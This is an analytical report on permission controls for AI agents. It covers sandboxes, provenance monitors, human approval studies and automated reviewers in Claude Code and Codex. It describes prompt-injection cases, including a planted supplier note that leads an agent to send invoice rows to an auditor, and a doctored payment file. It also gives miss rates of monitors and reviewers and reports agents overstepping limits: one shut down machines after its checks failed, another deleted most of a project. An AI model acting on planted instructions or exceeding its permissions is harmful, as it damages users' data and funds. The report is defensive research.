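Writing all these limits in advance is a lot to ask of users. One alternative is to infer what access a program needs from what its user does. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed building permissions into the actions people already take.

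In the simplest case, a user clicks "open" and picks a document. The operating system can show the list of files and pass only the chosen one to the application. The application gets no access to the rest of the disk, and the user doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt. Roesner and colleagues extended this to cameras, location and other resources. The system supplies a button, such as one for taking a photograph, and the application displays it in its own window. Pressing it takes a picture and gives the application only that picture.

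This only works if the user actually pressed the button and meant to. In this design, an application can't redraw or cover the button or generate fake clicks. The button also stays inactive until it has been fully visible for a fifth of a second, so an application can't make it appear under the user's finger at the last moment.

The researchers then examined 100 popular Android apps. At the time, installing an app gave it permanent access to everything it requested. Of 143 uses of a protected resource, 62% followed directly from something the user did and needed no lasting permission. Only five of the apps needed permanent access.

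An agent could use the same approach at the start of a task. A clerk who drags twelve invoices into the agent's window has shown which files the agent needs, so it could receive those twelve and not the rest of the mailbox. For regular work, Roesner and colleagues suggest permissions tied to a schedule. For example, the clerk might let the agent open new invoices at eight each morning.

The approach helps less once the agent is working by itself, because most of its tool calls follow from its own plan, with no click to show what the user wanted. An agent that operates the mouse and keyboard could also press the permission button itself, unless the system can tell its clicks from a person's. The design also controls which program receives a file, but not what the program does with it. Roesner and colleagues leave that problem to information-flow control.

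Fourteen years later, in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposals from researchers for letting users set agents' permissions. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement by ordinary code instead of a model's judgement. Each quality appeared in about half of the proposals, but none had all three.

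Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most of them either asked the user constantly or let a second model decide. The settings didn't always do what they appeared to. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser without the permission ChatGPT needed elsewhere. These products change quickly, so the faults may be gone by now, but a company that relies on such a setting should still test it.

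### The work of setting limits and keeping them

Boundaries take effort to set up, and a half-finished one can leave users thinking they are protected when they aren't. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. It doesn't run directly on Windows, and on Linux it needs extra packages. If one is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator who knows about the setting can configure Claude Code not to start in that case.

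The sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and the connectors that link it to other systems run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The accounts-payable agent's connection to the bank is probably one of these. A company could put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, which is safer but takes more work.

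Some tools don't work in a sandbox. Most database programs, for instance, ignore the proxy, so they can't connect even to an approved address. The user can exempt such a tool, but it then runs with all of the user's access. Exceptions tend to build up. Wang and colleagues observe that people widen an agent's limits each time they click "always allow", and that no product has a systematic way to narrow them again.

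Limits can also fail when something around them changes. Microsoft found that its agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool that bypassed the check, and that a connector could expand what it did after the company had approved it. Someone has to keep looking for such gaps. That work is probably worthwhile for an agent that does one job every day, because the same limits apply to every run. It is harder to justify for a one-time task.

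### Commands that look the same

Some rules can't separate good commands from bad ones, however carefully someone writes them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request to delete all the temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works and what is in the files, which the command doesn't show. They conclude that people have to stay involved in such decisions, and cite the number of products that ask for approval. That is weak evidence, since companies can adopt a safeguard because it is easy to build. The most common safeguard in their count was a limit on what the agent could reach.

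A good sandbox often makes it unnecessary to judge whether an action is safe. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell an agent to fetch some files with an ordinary-looking command. The command installs a second package, which sends the user's data to an attacker. Nobody could spot this from the command, and he doubts that an automated reviewer would either. But if the sandbox contains no private data and can't reach the attacker's server, the company doesn't need to know which packages are malicious. Similarly, if an agent is deleting temporary files and has only copies, it matters much less whether it deletes the right ones.

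A sandbox doesn't work when the agent has to change the live system. Microsoft told its agent to make five safety checks before shutting down unused virtual machines. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent relied on a similar past case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to shut machines down, so no access limit stopped it.

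Microsoft concludes that no policy can classify such an action from the command alone, because the risk also depends on the target and the evidence. For now, its agent can read freely, needs approval for every change, and can't delete anything. Microsoft may be giving up on fixed rules too early. Software outside the agent could have blocked the shutdown until all five checks had passed, though it couldn't have determined whether they were the right checks for that machine.

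### When each step is allowed and the result is not

Even good rules can miss a problem that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. Its user tells it to send only summary totals to the external auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. It is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable.

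Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which is visible only when the action is compared with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden account, is visible in the action itself. An allowlist of recipients can catch local violations but would let report.csv through.

A monitor built to catch this records what each file was made from. If the agent copies invoice rows into a report, the report inherits the history of those rows. Before the agent sends anything, the monitor compares that history with the user's instructions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It can then block the action on its own or supply the facts for an approval screen.

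The researchers let the monitor block actions in tests with two small open models, using 120 attacked runs for each. The first model's agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 runs when every action went ahead unchecked, and in 6 with the monitor. The second model's total fell from 58 to 7. On 120 harmless runs, each agent completed only four fewer tasks with the monitor than without it. In a separate test, the monitor caught 86% of cumulative violations, but only 20% when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps.

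The results depend on the monitor seeing everything the agent does. With some events hidden, the monitor caught only 64% of cumulative violations. It also disrupted harmless tasks by blocking anything it couldn't trace. Companies use many tools that don't report their actions in enough detail for such a monitor.

The monitor also relied on the user having said "summary totals only". The totals come from the same invoice rows as report.csv, so a rule against sending anything derived from those rows would block the totals too. Somebody has to specify that the totals are safe to send. If the user had asked the agent to "send the auditor what she needs", the monitor would have had no limit to enforce.

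### What software can check and what someone has to intend

A sandbox, allowlist or narrow credential can settle a question without human approval if someone can write the rule before the agent acts and software outside the agent has the facts to apply it. Many of the questions agents ask people meet both conditions.

| Question about the agent's action | Can a boundary decide it? |
|---|---|
| Can this script read the folder with the private keys? | Yes, the operating system can refuse |
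| Is this account number in the supplier records? | Yes, if the agent can't edit the records |
| Would this payment take today's total over the limit? | Yes, if the bank or another system keeps the total |
| Does this attachment contain invoice rows the user said not to send? | Often, if the system tracks what files are made from |
| Have all five safety checks passed? | Yes, if other software records the results |
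| Are those the right checks for this machine? | No, someone who knows the machine has to judge |
| Does the company want to make this payment? | No, someone with authority has to decide |

The two attacks that got past RANDORI show why the last kind of question is different. In both, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Whether or not the file has been changed, the agent reads it, extracts an account number and an amount, and sends them to the same payment tool. Since the data takes the same path either way, a rule about paths must allow both payments or block both. Garby and colleagues found that RANDORI blocked the attack when they removed its ability to make exceptions, but it then couldn't do the legitimate task either. Debenedetti's team had met the same case with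 CaMeL and placed it outside what their design was meant to prevent.

Better records can let software answer some of these questions. If suppliers signed their invoices digitally, the agent's payment tool could reject a file that an attacker had swapped in. The signature would prove who sent the invoice, but a genuine supplier can still bill the company for something that nobody there agreed to buy.

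## How well people judge the requests that agents put to them

Someone at a company has to decide whether to make a payment, but an agent without a sandbox also repeatedly asks people to approve scripts and commands. In 2026, several researchers measured how well people judge such requests, usually by planting harmful ones among ordinary ones and counting the refusals. The share of harmful requests that people caught ranged from about 14% to about 76%. Most of this variation probably comes from what people were doing and expecting when the harmful request arrived.

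### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's experiment had the lowest catch rate, 13.6%, and the set-up closest to ordinary work with a coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

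Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the results follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

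The reviewer alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Adding the person would have raised that to 943, or 89.6%. That is six more dangerous commands stopped in 1,053 sessions, but somebody would have had to answer every prompt in all of them.

This gain is smaller than people's overall catch rate of 13.6% would suggest. At that rate, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the software reviewer allowed. They refused 6, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people too. Someone who saw only a few doubtful requests a day might examine them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

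People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but fatigue may not explain the whole drop. The reviewer's rate stayed flat, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. If careful testers worked more slowly and fewer of them reached a fiftieth prompt, their absence from the later group would explain part of the drop.

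Some features of the experiment probably made people judge requests worse than they would at work. The project wasn't theirs, so the testers had nothing to lose if the agent wrecked it, and they had no reason to think that an approval prompt mattered to the study. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but a chart caption that Willison quotes calls them developers. This matters a little because testers may read fewer shell commands in their work than developers do.

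Other features of the test probably made people look better at judging commands than they are. They knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make a command look ordinary.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced that it was making the automated reviewer the default for most of its plans. Willison accepts that the reviewer does better than constant approval requests, but points out that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Even if people's true catch rate were three times the measured rate, they would still have approved more than half of those commands. The experiment covered only one kind of danger, so it is weak evidence of how people judge an email or a payment.

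Anthropic also has some evidence from real use, where people had something at stake. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do different work. Both percentages are also much higher than they would be across all sessions, because they cover only flagged ones.

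### Everyday actions and better screens

Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested 113 people with no professional software background, who therefore have more in common with a finance clerk. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks.

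One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per decision on average. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The other five overreaching actions, which included reading bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass, were each approved by 11 or 12 people. Without the phone call, the group would have blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

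Some of those approvals may not be mistakes. A person who sees that the assistant wants to confirm the flight may like the idea. Yan therefore distinguishes whether the task called for an action from whether the user wanted it. But people didn't always follow their own stated wishes. Before the simulated day began, another group answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do and then wrote standing rules. When the assistant later asked them about 56 overreach actions that they had said it should never take, they approved 24.

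The group that wrote rules also complicates the idea that fewer requests lead to more careful answers. For each of four kinds of action, they could tell the assistant to allow it, ask about it or never take it, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 requests each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Yan can't say why the rates differed, and the comparison is uneven because people saw only the requests that their own rules sent them. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. People in every group reported a similar, high sense of control.

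The wording and layout of a request also affect how well people judge it. Hossain and colleagues, whose monitor traces what each file was made from, compared four approval screens. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each screen to 20 of them. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
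|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| All of that, with the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a short statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with it, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two fullest screens performed the same, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

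Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about one unsafe request in four. It also took twice as long to read as the simplest one, and volunteers rated it considerably harder work. At 33 seconds each, forty requests would take the clerk 22 minutes of close reading every morning. Reading that closely might be worthwhile for a handful of payments, but few people would keep it up for scripts.

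### Why these people caught so much more

A browser game helps explain the gap between these results and Anthropic's. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and about a third of the commands are threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays.

| Study | What people were doing | Share of requests that were harmful | Requests per person | Catch rate |
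|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working on a coding project | One in a whole session | Often dozens | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest screen | Reviewing requests | 6 of 12 | 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | Supervising an assistant | 7 of 18 | 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Playing a game about spotting threats | About 34% | About 10 per play | About 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | Reviewing requests | 6 of 12 | 12 | 75.8% |

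The prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were trying to finish a project, whereas judging the requests was the main job in the other three studies. In those studies, harmful requests were also common enough that people soon learned to expect more, and the sessions ended before anyone had seen fifty. Yan's participants also had the advantage of reading about familiar things, such as bank records, in plain language. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the results.

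Many people can probably recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one, but they usually don't seem to be looking. Players in the game caught 88% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The commands weren't the same, and people who choose to play a game about agent security probably know more than most, but a gap this wide still suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the main reason for the testers' low figure.

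In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants ordinary jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of résumés, with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. The participants had no warning. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although three quarters had said they felt confident about spotting AI risks. Technical experts were often easier to deceive than other people. The study didn't test approval requests, so the 8.6% doesn't measure how often people catch a bad one. But the participants were in roughly the same position as a clerk who is busy with invoices and trusts the agent to help.

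People who catch most threats may also refuse many safe commands. In Wauters's game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players refused a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. Refusing has few consequences in a game, but at work it stops the agent and leaves the person to sort out what happens next, so people have a reason to lean towards approving.

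Dangerous requests are rare in real work, and the person answering is usually busy with another task, so the true catch rate for commands is probably closer to the lowest figure in the table than to the highest. None of these experiments tested people protecting their own systems.

### Commands that hide what they do

Reading a request carefully isn't enough if it leaves out the information needed to judge it. In Wauters's game, the threat players missed most often was a short command to run a project's "analyze" script, which sent data to an outside server. The script's contents appeared in the agent's history just above the prompt, but 65% of players still approved the command. Players missed the game's three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run malicious code.

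A player in this case could at least have scrolled up, but real prompts often give less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files, so approving a routine request to run a Python script authorises whatever code the script contains. A request to run the accounts-payable agent's matching script has the same problem.

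### What developers say about their own approvals

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 working developers who use coding agents. The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. But 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

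Developers who review code carefully or have heard of problems with agents still often approve actions without close review. Among those who closely review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some of its actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, the figure was 70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This second gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve.

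Developers who check a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were somewhat more careful about four of the seven kinds of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to look at. This explanation would fit the results from the four approval screens.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third that they skim them, and a fifth that they approve by default. A third also said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and eventually, they said, "I stopped caring", while others blamed deadlines.

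People sometimes have good reason to review requests less closely. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention because a sandbox confined the agent. Wu and colleagues likewise note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

In the same survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But people have to read a request to find out that it is risky, and 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a command whose danger was plain from its text. Both surveys rely on people's accounts of themselves, which are probably flattering.

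### Habituation before AI agents

People tend to respond less to a signal the more often they meet it without anything happening, which psychologists call habituation. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for habituation in people who repeatedly approve agents' requests.

Security researchers studied how people respond to permission requests and warnings long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite work from 2010 in which people accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study in which few Android users noticed or understood the permissions an app asked for when they installed it. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study as finding that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. Warnings still had some effect, and a large 2013 field study of web browsers found that the effect depended a good deal on their design.

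An agent's request can be harder to judge than a browser warning because the facts that matter may be several steps back, as they were with report.csv.

People may also get worse at judging requests over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight requires. A clerk who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for a year may be worse at noticing a bad match. The paper applies older research on automation to agents and doesn't measure the effect in people who approve agents' requests.

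### Reading a 97% approval rate

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier company figure of 93%. Approval rates prove very little on their own, though they are easy to collect and often cited in arguments against per-action approval.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous. Three people review them:

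| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% | 100% |
| Catches every danger but is too cautious | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | Usually none | About 30 of 990 | 97% | About 3% on average |

The perfect reviewer approves a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do. The other two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one stops every dangerous request and the other is useless.

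An approval rate limits how high the catch rate can be. If 10% of requests were dangerous, someone who refused 3% of all requests caught at most three in ten of the dangerous ones. If 3% or fewer were dangerous, that person could have caught all of them, so the approval rate sets no useful limit. Most requests from a coding agent are routine, so the dangerous share is very probably below 3%. Test requests planted among the real ones are a better way to check whether an approver is paying attention.

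A rising approval rate is nearly as hard to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines by the end. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general.

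Fewer comments and more approvals could mean that reviewers were paying less attention, or that the agents' code had improved. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they couldn't rule out the second explanation. The reviewers were still far from approving everything. They were judging finished work, which they could read in full and come back to later.

### Why users reject plans but not commands

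Claude Code can also show its user a plan before it starts work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't automatically approve everything they are shown.

Part of the difference is probably that people read plans and ignore commands, but the base rates differ here too. A safe plan may still solve the wrong problem or take an approach the user dislikes, and rejecting it early saves time. If four plans in ten need changes and three commands in a hundred need refusing, a person who reviewed both with equal attention would produce these same figures.

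Even so, people may be better at judging plans than commands. A plan is written in ordinary language, and the user is the best authority on whether it fits their own aims. Judging a command means predicting what a piece of software will do, which the people who wrote the software or an automated check may do better than the user. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reasons developers gave for stepping in while an agent was working. The most common reason, mentioned by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

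Checking an agent's plan in advance doesn't cover everything that happens afterwards. The accounts-payable agent could show the clerk a sensible plan for the morning's invoices, get it approved, and then read an invoice that an attacker had doctored to include an instruction.

### Which requests people tend to miss

The third premise of the argument against constant approval is that people often miss the dangerous requests. This is most true of technical commands that arrive frequently while someone is trying to finish something else, such as the clerk's forty script requests. The one direct experiment has real weaknesses, but approval would be a reasonable substitute for a sandbox only if the result were wrong by a very large margin. Even experts often miss the danger when a request names a script without showing its contents.

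People judge requests better when they get only a few a day, written in plain language, with the relevant facts on the screen. Under these conditions, people caught roughly 60% to 75% of the requests they should have refused. That leaves a lot of misses for a company with no other safeguard, and the figures come from short sessions with enough harmful requests to keep people alert. Human approval could still be quite useful as an extra check on an email to a supplier.

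The experiments provide only limited evidence about payments. About a third of the people who approved every action in Yan's study let the assistant buy travel insurance or a lounge pass that nobody had asked for, but the purchases cost $12 and $25 and the money was imaginary. There is good reason to expect more care from a finance manager releasing a $48,000 payment, who can check the order and the delivery record and will have to answer for a mistake. But a manager with forty payments to release in a morning can become as habituated as anyone else, and people at banks have approved payments that they should have stopped.

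The company could test part of the manager's work by planting a few invoices for goods that never arrived and counting how many the manager refuses. It would be harder to test whether the manager turns down a genuine invoice for something the company no longer wants, because the manager may be the one who decides whether the company still wants it.

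## Wider permissions and automated reviewers as answers to too many requests

A clerk who is tired of approving scripts can tell the agent to stop asking. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a request, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a programming language's interpreter. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

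OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no checks.

The fourth premise of the argument against constant approval is that constant requests lead users to loosen their existing boundaries. Users are clearly loosening some controls, but these aren't always boundaries, and the requests may not be the only reason.

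### What users loosen

In Claude Code, permission rules and the sandbox are separate. A broad rule stops the approval requests, but the sandbox, if it is on, still limits what commands can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends turning permission checks off only inside a container or virtual machine. Some of the sessions that started without checks may therefore have been well confined, though Anthropic doesn't report how many.

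In Codex, the same choices remove more protection. A broad rule lets matching commands run outside the sandbox, and Full Access, the setting that ends all requests, also turns off the sandbox.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which pointed out that approval prompts don't show a command's effect on files, also examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused any harm. The way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act automatically, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

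These counts don't show how much riskier automatic approval is. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that started with checks off. The two shares would be similar if automatic approval made no difference. This comparison is very rough because the figures cover different products and dates. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many uneventful sessions used each setting. The reports do show that the damage can be serious. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the outcome was known, 40% involved something that couldn't be recovered.

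### Whether the requests are to blame

The researchers conclude that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to allow everything. Trębacz and colleagues also blame friction for the move to Full Access. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested how the same users would behave with fewer requests.

Some people would want agents to work unattended even if approval requests were rare. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who runs three or four sessions at once. He started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pieces of work the next morning. A single approval request could have stalled that job for hours, so even a sandbox that removed most requests might not have been enough. The article appears on Anthropic's website and features satisfied customers, but it is still good evidence of this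 demand.

Boundaries can also lead people to loosen restrictions. In 41 of the 290 reports, a sandbox fitted the job badly. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary tests and software builds, and the product then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox. According to the researchers, repeated offers led people to turn the sandbox off. In another case, a user of the coding agent Cursor switched off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

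An experiment could separate these causes by randomly giving some users a well-fitted sandbox and others the usual requests, then comparing how many in each group later turned their protections off. Without such an experiment, the fourth premise is probably right that requests are a cause, but it leaves out badly fitted boundaries and the wish to leave agents running. A company that sets up a sandbox for its accounts-payable agent should check that the matching script works in it, because otherwise the clerk will have a good reason to turn the sandbox off.

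### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by letting a second model answer approval requests. The agent can then work for hours without a person, while the second model still checks the agent's riskier actions.

Anthropic calls this auto mode in Claude Code. It gives the reviewer the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block. The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

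Anthropic doesn't show the reviewer the agent's explanations, because an agent that has made a mistake may give a convincing reason for it, such as that the user had already agreed, and the reviewer could be persuaded too. Anthropic also withholds the output of the agent's tools, because planted instructions arrive through it. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious text.

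If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, a reviewer without this material can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed. Anthropic tried showing the reviewer everything, but the reviewer got worse at spotting overreach. Showing the reviewer only the tool calls led it to block actions that users had plainly asked for.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and is told to block if in doubt. Only actions it flags go to the second, where the model reasons about the action before deciding, so the second stage can't catch anything the first missed. The second stage corrects many false alarms, but it can also release a dangerous action that the first stage caught.

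| Anthropic's test set for the first version | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

With auto mode, Anthropic accepted that more actions that should be blocked would get through, in return for far fewer interruptions. That is a reasonable trade for someone who would otherwise turn the checks off, but Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

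### Reviewing everything or only the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, is narrower in scope. Codex keeps working in its sandbox, and the automated reviewer sees only the requests that would otherwise go to a person, most of which involve leaving the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews the requests without granting Codex new permissions.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
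|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Shell commands, web requests and most other actions outside the project folder, with or without a sandbox | Actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and tool outputs |
| Can it look things up? | The harness supplies some facts, such as whether a code repository is public | Yes, it can run read-only checks |
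| After a refusal | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user |
| After repeated refusals | Requests go back to a person | Codex stops the current task |

The two companies disagree about what the reviewer should see. OpenAI's reviewer can look up who owns a file before the agent deletes it, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning.

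A user can approve an action that Auto-review has refused. This approval is much narrower than clicking "always allow" because it covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry and may refuse it again.

Auto mode began as an optional preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and by November it had extended this to every plan for people working in a terminal or VS Code. Users who had already chosen another default kept it. Manual approval is still the default for organisations using Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law and for unattended runs. In unattended runs, the harness refuses any call that needs approval unless someone has arranged another way to approve it.

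Most new Claude Code users therefore no longer begin by approving each command. They have to choose to do so.

### What the companies' own tests show

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

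In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent then overwrites the project's history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

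Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review mostly on artificial cases. It caught 90.3% of those in which the agent went too far by sending data out, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It also caught 99.3% of planted instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. That rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers added attacks that deleted or altered data, although they often agreed with Auto-review's assessment that the attacks it allowed weren't serious.

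Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that OpenAI staff had approved. This suggests that it rarely blocks actions people would allow. The result is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, because the staff may not have read the requests closely.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret and used them only for the retest, so the improvement didn't come only from tuning the reviewer to attacks Anthropic had already seen. In the comparison with 1,053 testers, the reviewer missed 11%.

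In a separate test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the reviewer had almost nothing to stop, because fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with no checks. Against an OpenAI model in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that reduction could be due to the sandbox, which Full Access turns off. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

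Anthropic's figures from real use have a different problem: they depend on which sessions its safety systems flagged. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If each mode had 10 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the amount of harm was the same. Anthropic doesn't report the totals that would rule this out. The sessions also came only from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A controlled comparison would assign the modes at random and examine a sample of all sessions.

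### Independent tests on unclear requests

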